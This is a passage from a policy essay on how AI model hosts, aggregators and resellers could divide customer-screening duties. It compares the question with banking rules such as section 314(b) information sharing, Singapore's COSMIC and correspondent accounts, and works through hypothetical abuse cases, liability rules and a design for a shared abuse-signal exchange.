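The aggregator should send the copies to the custodian every day while it is healthy. American bankruptcy law generally prevents a firm from ending a contract just because the other party has gone bankrupt, or from seizing the bankrupt firm's property without the court's permission. Evolve had to ask a judge to restore its access to Synapse's system. The contract should also bar the aggregator from selling its user records, which might be among its few valuable assets. The CFPB's judgment against Synapse prohibits the sale of customer information, but it came more than a year after the company collapsed.

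A host could also reconcile its records with the custodian's. If its June logs contain 9,000 user codes from an aggregator and the custodian's list has only 8,400 of them, the host can ask about the other 600 while the aggregator still has staff to answer. The comparison would not reveal false names attached to real codes, so the host would also need test accounts.

If a solvent aggregator refuses to share its records, the host can credibly threaten to cut it off, but doing so wouldn't produce the records. The custodian's copy would let the host investigate the one user it is worried about without shutting out thousands of others.

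A model provider is one step further from the user when its model runs on a cloud platform. On Amazon Bedrock, the aggregator is AWS's customer and the users are the aggregator's customers, so Anthropic would need AWS to request the record from the custodian. Anthropic's contract with AWS should say how quickly AWS must make the request, and whether Anthropic may ask the custodian directly if AWS does not.

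## Section 314(b) information sharing and the exchange of abuse signals

A host that can identify every user behind one aggregator still doesn't know what those users did elsewhere. Banks have the same problem, because a criminal can divide his business among several of them. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that also tightened the rules on foreign correspondent accounts, lets American banks share what they know with each other.

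### One customer at three banks

Victor Hale advertises holiday flats that don't exist. In one week, eight people each send about $1,900 to his account at bank A. He moves $15,000 to his account at bank B, then on to his account at bank C, where he withdraws it in cash over three days.

Bank A sees eight modest payments that could be rent for real flats. Bank B sees a customer moving money between his own accounts. Bank C sees cash withdrawals by someone whose money came from another account in his name. Any of them might find this slightly odd, but none has enough to act on. When a victim complains to A, A learns that its customer may be a fraudster, but it can't see what happened to the money after it reached B, and B and C still don't know about the suspected fraud.

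### How A can ask the other banks

The rule that implements section 314(b), set out in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, works as follows:

1. A checks that it is eligible. The rule covers financial institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering programme, and associations made up entirely of such institutions. FinCEN can exclude whole classes of institution.
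2. A files a notice with FinCEN. The notice lasts a year, and A must file a new one to go on sharing.
3. A takes reasonable steps to verify that B and C have filed notices too, either from a list that FinCEN gives to participants or by asking them.
4. A tells B and C what it suspects about Victor and asks what they have seen.
5. B and C may use the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with other anti-money-laundering rules. They may not use it for marketing or anything else.
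6. All three banks keep the information secure and confidential. The procedures they already use for customers' private financial information are enough.
7. If B or C now suspects Victor of money laundering and has a duty to report suspicious activity, it must file a report. If he is still at it, the bank must also telephone law enforcement and its supervisor immediately.

In return, the banks get a safe harbor. Victor can't successfully sue A for sharing information about him or for not telling him. A loses this protection to the extent that it skips the notice, the check on the other bank, or the limits on use and security. B and C don't have to answer, since participation is voluntary.

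A bank can share the facts behind a suspicious-activity report, but it may not share the report or disclose that one exists, because the subject might hear of it and move his money. According to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026), the 314(b) program sets no other limit on the type of data banks can share, and banks that have worked on a case together can file one joint report.

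Until recently, Victor's case would have troubled a cautious bank lawyer, because it begins with fraud and the rule mentions only money laundering and terrorism. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet with one that expressly covers suspected fraud. According to the US Treasury, its examples of what banks can share include IP addresses, surveillance video, several accounts with the same or similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart. Sidley's *Beyond AML* adds device identifiers and decisions about opening accounts. AI hosts and resellers also record most of this information.

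The new fact sheet also lets A warn banks that have no known connection with Victor. Under OCC's *Notification* (2026), a participant may share information even if it has no reason to believe the information relates to any of the recipient's customers. A therefore doesn't have to trace the money to C first. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, the banks can also share in real time, which matters because Victor needs only three days to empty his account.

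### Who takes part and what it achieves

More than 7,000 institutions had joined the 314(b) program by the end of 2020, according to FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting*. They included 4,279 banks and credit unions, about two in five of the roughly 10,000 in the country. Orrick's *FinCEN highlights use of BSA reporting data* (2023) gives a total of over 7,600 for the 2022 fiscal year. *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, an article by the compliance vendor Sphinx, gives about 6,100 for 2026 and compares it with the more than 324,000 firms that file reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. That comparison probably understates participation, since not every firm that files reports is eligible to share.

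There is little evidence of the program's effect. Suspicious-activity reports that mentioned it rose from 14,997 in 2018 to 17,384 in 2020. Some came from banks that had asked another bank for information and used the answer, and others from banks that examined their own customer after receiving such a question. Only 1,523 institutions filed these reports in 2020, about one for every five participants. FinCEN also found eight reports that cited the program among the nominations for its 2021 law-enforcement awards, and in all eight the sharing had helped the bank's investigation. However, police nominate their successes, so these cases don't show how often sharing fails to help an investigation.

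The best-documented reason for not participating is legal doubt. According to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, many banks were wary of discussing suspected fraud because they weren't confident that the law protected them. The 2026 guidance should help, but a later administration could rewrite it, and the industry wants Congress to write the protection for sharing fraud information into the statute. Himamauli Das of K2 Integrity, a consultancy, thinks banks now have "fewer reasons not to participate".

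Some small banks probably also stay out because they rarely need to ask questions themselves. When C answers A's question, C's staff do the work and A gets much of the benefit, so a bank in C's position may see little point in registering.

### COSMIC and its thresholds

Singapore's scheme has far fewer members and a higher threshold for sharing. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC on 1 April 2024 with six large banks. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, a bank can share information about a customer whose behaviour raises red flags that meet set thresholds. An American bank needs only to suspect possible money laundering or terrorist activity. At launch, COSMIC covered only three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and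 the financing of weapons proliferation.

Sharing on COSMIC was voluntary at first. Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* reported in 2024 that MAS planned to make some of it compulsory after the banks had dealt with practical problems. Compulsory sharing would prevent members from taking information without giving any, but it could also encourage them to report doubtful cases to protect themselves. COSMIC's thresholds for sharing limit that risk by giving banks a reason not to share every vague worry.

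By August 2026 MAS could cite additional suspicious-transaction reports, newly discovered networks and "a significant number" of closed accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. These results don't show how many of the closed accounts belonged to criminals. MAS acknowledges the risk that banks will drop legitimate customers (undue de-risking). It still plans to extend COSMIC within two years to more large banks and to risks beyond the first three, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

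### What AI companies share so far

The AI industry has an agreement to share information, but only among the largest companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as potential attackers and the indicators that identify them, and dangerous capabilities. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms take part in the sharing, and the Forum has helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

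This information comes from the Forum itself. The categories could cover a banned customer who attacks a model, but they don't explicitly cover one who uses it to write scam emails. The Forum has not published how many warnings its members exchange.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun to use the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms. Anthropic had said in February that other firms corroborated some of its findings about Chinese developers, so at least some direct exchange takes place.

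The White House promised to help on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told government departments that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum contains four commitments:

- share information with American AI companies about the foreign actors and their tactics;
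- enable the companies to coordinate better against them;
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping distillation;
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

These commitments apply to model copying, not to fraud, cyberattacks on third parties or weapons research. The memorandum also gave companies no equivalent of the section 314(b) safe harbor, and Just Security expected their lawyers to remain cautious until the government clarified the law. H.R. 8283, the stalled bill on model copying, would add a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to share information with the government.

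### What holds back wider sharing

CNAS attributes the slow progress partly to each firm seeing only part of a campaign, and partly to cloud platforms' privacy promises to their customers. Within a platform, the security, trust-and-safety and commercial teams may also each hold part of the evidence, and complicated contracts with developers can leave it unclear who should act on it.

One legal doubt concerns antitrust law, which makes companies nervous about cooperating with competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an exemption. But CNAS finds that these protections don't clearly cover distillation, since the copier abuses a commercial service without hacking into anything. Sharing information about customers who write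 scam emails would raise the same problem. The 2015 act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

The Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may disclose about their customers' communications and records. One exception allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. Anthropic could plausibly invoke it against someone who copies Claude or pays with a stolen card, but a scam against strangers less clearly threatens Anthropic's property. The act is more lenient about disclosing account records to another private company than about disclosing the content of communications. Companies should therefore find it easier to defend exchanging card and account details than exchanging prompts.

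CNAS wants the Justice Department and the FTC to issue guidance on both laws. It also proposes a forum, perhaps based on the Frontier Model Forum, that would include aggregators such as OpenRouter and developers such as xAI, which was not a Frontier Model Forum member in June 2026. Members would contribute hashes of suspicious signals. A hash is a code calculated from a piece of data, and two firms can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same data without showing it to each other. Social media companies already use hashes to find copies of terrorist videos.

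### A record that a provider and a reseller could exchange

If user code 4471 on a reseller's account writes fake bank messages, the provider that runs the model can describe the misuse, and the reseller can look up the email address and card behind the code. Together they could produce a short record:

| Field | Example | Use to another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Hashes of the email address, telephone number and company registration number | Recognises the same person or company at sign-up |
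| Payment fingerprint | Hash of the card number | Recognises an old card behind a new email address |
| Misuse category | Phishing, confirmed by staff | Shows whether the misuse matters for its own product |
| Action taken | Account closed on 3 March | Shows how seriously the first firm took it |
| Case details | Reference number, contact and deletion date | Lets it ask questions and correct mistakes |

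Plain hashes protect less than they seem to, because anyone with a list of a million email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. The hashes should therefore depend on a secret key held by an independent operator, who should also limit how many searches each member can make. Many small resellers never see card numbers because a payment company collects them. The payment company would have to supply a fingerprint of each card, calculated the same way for every reseller.

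In Singapore, MAS has tested similar protections with five banks that pool data to detect scams. According to The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning*, account numbers are hashed so that only the contributing bank can identify the accounts, and the organisers will delete all the data when the trial ends.

### A banned user at a second reseller

Two hypothetical aggregators, Quill and Harbour, buy access to the same model from the same host. A man uses Quill to write 400 messages made to look as if they came from a bank.

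1. On 3 March the host's staff confirm the misuse and send Quill the user code and the category, phishing.
2. Quill finds the account, closes it and sends the record to the exchange.
3. On 6 March the man signs up at Harbour with a new email address and telephone number but the same card. Harbour searches the exchange and finds a match on the card.
4. Harbour keeps him off the strongest models for now and asks Quill about the case. Quill replies that its staff reviewed the messages and that the account holder didn't dispute the closure.
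5. Harbour asks the new customer for identification and an explanation.

If he is the same man and has no good answer, Harbour refuses him and adds its decision to the record. But the card may belong to a marketing firm whose 40 employees share it, and the new customer may be a colleague who has done nothing wrong. In that case Harbour opens the account and notes the result, so that the next reseller doesn't ask her the same questions.

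If the man had also changed his card, Harbour would have found nothing. The host might still have noticed the same fake messages coming from Harbour's account and asked about the new user code. If Harbour had bought from a different host, the two hosts could have noticed the repetition only by comparing prompt hashes, and a small change in wording can prevent an exact match. An exchange would therefore work best against people who have few spare cards and identities.

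### Privacy, mistakes, competition and tipping off

Users who type medical or business secrets into a chatbot could reasonably fear that an exchange would share those secrets across the industry. The record above contains no prompts, and members should be able to add someone only after staff have confirmed serious misuse. Section 314(b)'s limits on use are also worth copying, because otherwise a reseller could search the exchange to learn which of its customers also buy from a competitor. These safeguards address most of the concern, but an account closed at one company can still affect a person's application to another.

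Mistakes are a bigger problem, and they are why a match should never lead to automatic refusal. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a million people sign up with member resellers each month, 200 of them are returning abusers, and the exchange recognises 120 of those. If 1 in 1,000 honest newcomers shares a card or telephone number with a banned user, the exchange also flags about 1,000 innocent people, so roughly nine out of ten matches would be wrong.

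Section 314(b) does little for innocent customers, because it shields a bank from liability even if the bank doesn't tell them what it shared. Mastercard's list of terminated merchants has a similar weakness. An AI exchange could offer users the same notice, outside appeals and deletion dates as a shared list of banned resellers. It could also require each member to investigate for itself before refusing anyone, and it could send corrections to every firm that received the record. Requiring two identifiers to match instead of one would sharply reduce false matches, but it would also miss people who had changed their email address and phone number.

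According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably be legal under existing antitrust law, though companies would have to analyse each arrangement separately. As with a shared list of banned resellers, companies would be safer exchanging facts than agreeing whom to refuse. Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would reduce the remaining legal uncertainty.

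The risk of tipping off scammers is the hardest objection to answer, because avoiding it conflicts with telling innocent users why they were refused. A scammer who learns that his card identified him will get another one. A sensible compromise is to tell a refused user the category of misuse and how to appeal, but not which identifier matched, and to delay the notice if police ask for time. This still warns a guilty user that the resellers are comparing records.

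A dishonest reseller could also join the exchange and search for its own false accounts to learn which ones a host had discovered. Banks have some protection against this because section 314(b) admits only institutions that must have anti-money-laundering programmes, and each must verify that the institution it shares information with is registered. An AI exchange would have to vet its members itself, and it could let small resellers submit records and receive warnings about their own customers without letting them search. Limits on searches would slow down a dishonest member that got through the vetting, but would not stop it from checking its most valuable accounts.

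## What the cases share, where they differ, and how AI screening duties could be divided

Sharing warnings about customers helps only if some firm has checked those customers. The financial cases differ on which firm that should be. In the table, the middle firm is the one between the customer and the firm that holds the account or runs the network.

| Arrangement | Who meets the customer | Who sees activity | Who can cut off access | Who pays for a failure | Is the middle firm supervised? |
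|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, UK and EU | Both firms, though only one does the checks | Each firm, on its own accounts | Each firm, on its own accounts | The relying firm | Yes, as a condition |
| Reliance, US banks | Both firms, though only one does the checks | Each firm, on its own accounts | Each firm, on its own accounts | The other firm, if the bank met the conditions | Yes, by a federal regulator |
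| Correspondent account | The respondent | The respondent in full, the correspondent through payment messages | The respondent for one customer, the correspondent for the whole bank | Each bank for its own failures | Yes, at home, with uneven quality |
| Nested account | The nested bank | The nested bank; the correspondent may not know it exists | The nested bank for one customer, the respondent for the nested bank | Each bank for its own failures | Unevenly; Hanover Bank had no office to inspect |
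| Payable-through account | The respondent | The correspondent, directly | The correspondent, for one customer if each has a subaccount | Each bank for its own failures | Yes, at home |
| Money-transfer agents | The shop | The company, in its database | The company, for one transfer or one shop | Mostly the company | Partly; the company must monitor its shops |
| Card payments | The facilitator | The facilitator, acquirer and network | Any of the three | The seller, then the facilitator, then the acquirer | Mainly through contracts |
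| Bank and fintech | The fintech | The fintech and middleware company; the bank may see only a total | The bank, by freezing the pool | In Synapse's case, customers | Rarely; the supervisor holds the bank responsible |
| Sharing under section 314(b) | Each bank, its own customers | Each bank, its own part | Each bank, its own accounts | Each bank for its own failures | No middle firm; every member has anti-money-laundering duties |

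### Control and supervision

In every case with a middle firm, regulators or card networks have placed an enforceable duty on the firm that can cut off access, even if it never met the customer. The duty is heaviest when no public supervisor watches the middle firm. A sponsor bank stays responsible for its fintechs' customers, and an acquirer owes the refund if a payment facilitator can't pay. A correspondent bank has a lighter duty because its respondent is already supervised, so it must vet the respondent but doesn't have to check the respondent's customers.

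No public authority supervises how AI resellers check their customers, and hosts can cut resellers off. The pattern across these cases therefore suggests that an AI host's duty should be closer to a sponsor bank's than to a correspondent bank's.

Some cases don't fit the pattern. Under British and European reliance rules, the middle firm has a supervisor but the relying firm is still fully responsible, probably because the customer is also the relying firm's customer. In the Paddle case, the FTC collected from the middle firm. After Synapse failed, the order against Evolve carried no fine, and customers were left with the shortfall despite the bank's legal responsibility. Correspondent banks have paid large penalties to governments, but most of the victims who sued them lost.

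These cases are also well known because something went wrong. They show where rule-makers put the duty, but they are weaker evidence that putting it there prevents crime. Fraud reports about MoneyGram, for example, rose while it was under a regulator's order.

In AI, knowledge is also split between firms. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). The firms that build products on the models know how people will use them, but they are often smaller and have less technical skill. Legislators or the industry could divide the duty to screen customers in four main ways.

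### The provider stays ultimately responsible

A provider could let resellers do the checks but still answer to a regulator for any they skipped or did badly. Reliance on third-party due diligence works this way in Britain and the EU. The regulator would have one solvent company to question, and that company could not escape responsibility by blaming a reseller that had since closed. The provider would also have a reason to test its resellers, because it would be liable for their mistakes.

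But the provider may be unable to see those mistakes. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor a wrapper's users. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides an AI system into layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, so that the law can hold whoever controls a layer liable for failures there. Recording one firm as the system's owner would not by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control. On this principle, Amazon would be responsible for monitoring requests on Bedrock.

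*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) also argues that developers should keep their full obligations, including incident reporting, but that public policy should not treat these obligations as a complete substitute for authority further down the chain.

### The provider may rely on certified resellers

Under a second division, an auditor or public agency would certify resellers. A provider that accepted a certified reseller's checks would face no penalty if those checks failed, unless the provider had reason to doubt them. American banks have a similar protection when they rely on another institution's customer checks.

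Resellers would have a reason to seek certification. A certified study app could offer a model that its uncertified competitors could not, and its users would show a passport to one firm instead of three. But AI has no equivalent of the federal examiners who back American banks' certificates. Ansari found a similar gap when he assessed what AI companies could achieve through voluntary commitments. Technical proofs of which model ran, and on what hardware, need a trusted outside verifier, which self-regulation doesn't provide, though he accepts that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could serve as one.

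Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss registering or authorising AI companies but don't propose a safe harbor. They warn that entry requirements can favour established firms and that governing organisations in this way can lead to merely formal compliance.

### The provider answers for resellers as for agents

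A reseller's employee might knowingly sell access to a gang of fraudsters whose members have all passed every required identity check. A provider responsible only for the checks could defend itself by showing that the reseller had done them. If the reseller counted as the provider's agent, the provider would owe the gang's victims compensation anyway.

The case for this rule is that the provider chose the reseller, earns money from its sales and can cut it off. Victims could also collect from the provider when the reseller is bankrupt. In money transfer, however, the law has rarely imposed such a rule, and MoneyGram's duty to refund customers for its agents' lapses came from a settlement.

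The main weakness is that many resellers run their own businesses. A hospital software company that builds a product on Claude doesn't act on Anthropic's behalf, and Anthropic can't inspect everything it does. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes a model's safety guardrails, some liability should shift from the developer to the downstream firm or user. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that when a product makes a model much more capable, as an advanced coding agent does, the company that built the product is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility.

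The agency rule therefore suits resellers of plain access better than firms that build their own products.

European law has a partial equivalent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, to the makers of defective components and software. But a reseller's failure to check who was using a model doesn't obviously make the model defective.

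### Each firm has its own public duty

A legislature could instead require every firm in the chain to check its direct customer, and let a regulator penalise any that fail to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the economic argument for this from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a party with nothing to lose under the rules has an incentive to spend too little on prevention.

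Egan and Heim argue for a public duty on one link, the firms that rent out computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that regulators inspect cloud providers' customer records and usage logs, with penalties that could rise from fines to access bans or even criminal prosecution. Both proposals mainly concern customers who train models. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models, including when a reseller became aware of them.

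Critics can point to the EU AI Act, which already divides duties among developers, suppliers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds it unclear which of them must identify and reduce the privacy risks that arise while a system is in use. The business has to assess those risks, but it depends on information from the system's supplier, which in turn needs information from the model's developer. If responsibility for screening customers were just as unclear, each of the three firms might assume that another had done the screening.

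The cost would also be high. A two-person study app would need compliance procedures, and the state would need an agency to supervise thousands of such firms. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some critics say identity checks by cloud providers would conflict with privacy law.

If several firms breach their duties, a court has to divide liability among them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado statute divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when a covered automated system materially influences a decision that leads to a claim under the state's discrimination law. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* draws on the American law on cleaning up polluted land to propose that each contributor be liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. In practice that law can be much harsher, because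 American courts often hold one polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves that the harm can be divided. A small wrapper in that position would be ruined.

### Why a small reseller skips a $50 check

An example with invented figures shows why the choice between these rules matters. Suppose each customer of a reseller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using a model to cause $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500 per customer, so a $50 check that always stops the harmful customer is worth making.

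The reseller has only $2 million of assets. If it has to compensate the victims, it loses those assets and closes, and somebody else bears the other $48 million. Its expected loss is therefore $2 million divided by 100,000, or $20 per customer, so skipping the check saves it a net $30 per customer. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a firm that can't pay a judgment has less reason to fear one. With these figures, a reseller would need at least $5 million at stake before the check paid for itself.

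Upstream liability gives the host a reason to want the check done. If the host must pay whatever the reseller can't, its expected loss is $480 per unchecked customer. For each customer, it could give the reseller the full $50, spend another $10 testing whether the checks happen, and still be $420 better off.

Insurance can work too, if it is compulsory. No reseller would voluntarily pay a premium of about $500 to avoid a loss of $20. But if the host or the law required $50 million of cover, an insurer could charge about $500 for each unchecked customer and very little for each checked one, so the reseller would check. The insurer has to be able to tell checked customers from unchecked ones. If it charges every reseller the same average price, the reseller again saves money by skipping the check.

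A bond is money that the reseller forfeits if a customer it failed to check causes harm. To reach the $5 million level, this reseller would have to put up $3 million more than it has. It could pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. The surety would pay the victims and then claim the money back from the reseller, which could still lose only $2 million. The incentive to check customers would have to come from the surety's fee and inspections, much as with insurance. The victims would still be $45 million short.

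### Where the example misleads

The example assumes that the check always works. If it stops only 1 in 20 harmful customers, it prevents $25 of harm for $50 and isn't worth making. It breaks even at 1 in 10. Resellers in the Claude grey market recruit real people to pass identity checks, so a cheap check may well stop fewer than that. A customer who fails one reseller's check can also go to another, and then the check hasn't prevented the harm.

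It also assumes that victims can find the right defendant and win. If they succeed only one time in ten, the host expects to lose $48 per unchecked customer instead of $480, and it too would rather skip the $50 check. That success rate may be optimistic, given how American courts have treated victims who sued banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability law can handle AI harms, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. A public fine for failing to check would not depend on tracing any particular harm, which is a good reason not to leave enforcement to private suits.

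Averages hide differences in risk between customers. If 1 customer in 100 carried all the risk, the expected harm would be $50,000 for that customer and nothing for the other 99. A firm that could identify the risky group, for example by asking which customers want the strongest models for security or laboratory work, could spend far more than $50 on screening each of them and not screen anyone else.

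The $20 figure also leaves out risks that don't depend on the company's assets, such as the risk that the owner goes to prison or the host closes the reseller's account. Nobody knows the real probability or size of the harm either, so a calculation like this can show whether a rule encourages a reseller to spend more or less, but not how much it should spend.

### One request under each division

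A user who signs up as Nadia Brandt asks a coding app to find which servers on a list have a known security flaw and to break into one to prove it. A hospital may have hired her to test its defences, or she may be a criminal. The app is a wrapper that sends her request to an aggregator, which sends it to Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon runs a Claude model.

Suppose first that the model is an ordinary one, whose help adds little to what public tools already offer.

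| Division | Identifies | Monitors | Reports | Terminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider responsible | The wrapper, to Anthropic's minimum standard | Amazon, on terms agreed with Anthropic | Amazon to Anthropic, after the aggregator traces the user | The wrapper, or Amazon if it fails to act |
| Certified resellers | The wrapper, if certified; otherwise the aggregator | Amazon | The wrapper to Amazon and to its certifier | The wrapper; the certifier can also withdraw its certificate |
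| Resellers as agents | The aggregator, if Amazon appointed it, checks the wrapper | Amazon, which also watches the aggregator | The aggregator to Amazon | The aggregator, on Amazon's instructions |
| Public duty on each firm | The wrapper checks Nadia, the aggregator checks the wrapper, and Amazon checks the aggregator | Each firm, its own traffic | Each firm to a public authority, in serious cases | Each firm, its own direct customer |

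For this model, a payment card and a lasting user code would probably be enough identification under any of the four. A public duty on each firm seems the best fit, as long as it requires no more than that, because the wrapper is the only firm that deals with Nadia and no other firm would have to collect her details. If the wrapper ignored its duty, the regulator could penalise it without proving that Amazon or Anthropic was at fault.

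Now suppose the model can write a working attack on its own.

| Division | Identifies | Monitors | Reports | Terminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider responsible | Anthropic or a firm it hires, before Nadia gets access | Amazon, with filters that act before the model answers and stored logs | Amazon to Anthropic, the same day | Amazon, immediately |
| Certified resellers | A reseller that has passed tests with false identities | Amazon | The reseller and Amazon to each other and to the certifier | Amazon, without waiting for the reseller |
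| Resellers as agents | The aggregator, under procedures that Amazon writes and inspects | Amazon | The aggregator to Amazon, the same day | Amazon, which also pays for the aggregator's lapses |
| Public duty on each firm | The wrapper, which must register before it offers the model | Each firm, with Amazon's filters acting first | Each firm to a public authority, within hours | Any firm that confirms the misuse, and the others must follow |

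A public duty on each firm is no longer enough, because one careless wrapper company could let an attacker in. The host should have ultimate responsibility because it can stop the request. Certification could still save work, but it shouldn't excuse the host if the check fails. On Bedrock, the host is Amazon, and Anthropic would answer for the standards it sets and for acting on what Amazon reports.

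Identification also makes monitoring less intrusive. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining weak signals. An automated classifier's warning and a sudden rise in computing use could together justify opening a few stored logs, unless the activity fits the known purpose of a verified user. If the verifier has confirmed that Nadia works for a security firm under contract to the hospital, and the addresses on her list belong to the hospital, Amazon has little reason to read further. If the addresses belong to a bank in another country, Amazon should block the request and ask her about it.

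Biology calls for a shorter chain between provider and customer. Suppose Nadia asks instead how to make a virus spread more easily. She may need only one good answer, and few honest users of a general coding app would ask. The provider could offer that capability only to research institutions it has vetted itself, with no wrapper or aggregator in between. Anthropic already limits its Mythos models to approved partners. Without an intermediary, the four ways of dividing screening duties hardly differ, because the firm that identifies the customer also controls access. They still differ when Mythos is offered on a cloud platform, because the provider can approve the customer but the platform has to do the monitoring.

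An ordinary model can become dangerous after release. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Goemans and colleagues. A wrapper could give an ordinary model similar tools. The screening duty should therefore depend on what the finished product can do, and a company whose wrapper adds such tools should have to tell the host. Contracts may need to allow faster changes. Google Cloud promises customers 30 days' notice before it moves a generally available feature into its stricter category, which is a long time if someone has just found a way to make the model dangerous.

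The arrangements in the tables also need a public authority to receive the reports. Banks send theirs to a national financial intelligence unit, but AI companies have no equivalent for customer misuse. Ansari recommends learning from aviation, which separates incident reports from liability and leaves investigation to bodies independent of both airlines and regulators. When reports can lead to liability, firms tend to suppress them, and a wrapper that expected a fine for each bad user it reported would soon stop reporting them.

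### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

A bank needs a licence, and losing it ends the business, whereas anyone with a payment card can set up a wrapper in an afternoon. Licensing every wrapper would be out of proportion to the risk from ordinary models. Registering firms that offer the most dangerous models would cover far fewer companies, but it would not stop an intermediary that a hostile government controls. Ansari judged 13 of 20 technical controls adequate against an unsophisticated user, 3 against a user with a state's resources, and none against an intermediary with a state's resources. These are his own judgments, but they are consistent with what happened when resellers with thousands of false accounts attacked the ordinary sales channels.

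A single use of an AI model can cause harm, whereas money laundering usually takes many payments. A bank that notices the pattern late can sometimes still freeze the remaining money, and victims in the MoneyGram case eventually got refunds. But nobody can take back an answer that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Checks before access and filters on each request therefore matter more for AI than reports filed afterwards, while much of the banking system's effort goes into monitoring and reporting.

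An AI host can also read its customers' requests. Identity therefore matters less when a request is plainly malicious, but monitoring is much more invasive because the same logs contain medical questions, legal worries and unpublished work. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and finds the law on it underdeveloped. A statute that copied the banks' duty to monitor would need limits that banking law has never had to set, such as who may read a prompt, what suspicion justifies reading it, and how long the host may keep it.

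Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without an account. A cloud platform that rents out machines or serves such models still has a customer it can identify, but a person who runs a model on a home computer uses no wrapper, aggregator or host, so none of the duties in the tables apply. The capability gap between open and closed models limits how much this matters, but users can narrow it by using more computing power on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Strict screening of a closed model makes most sense while no open model can do the same dangerous thing.

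Cash poses a similar problem for banks because people can also use it without an account. But criminals usually want to deposit it eventually, and the bank can then ask where it came from. Some AI misuse must also pass a later check. A person with a design for a pathogen may have to order synthetic DNA, and under the US government's AI Action Plan, federally funded researchers are to use suppliers that screen their customers. A cyberattack may not face a later check, because the attacker can launch it from the computer used to write it.
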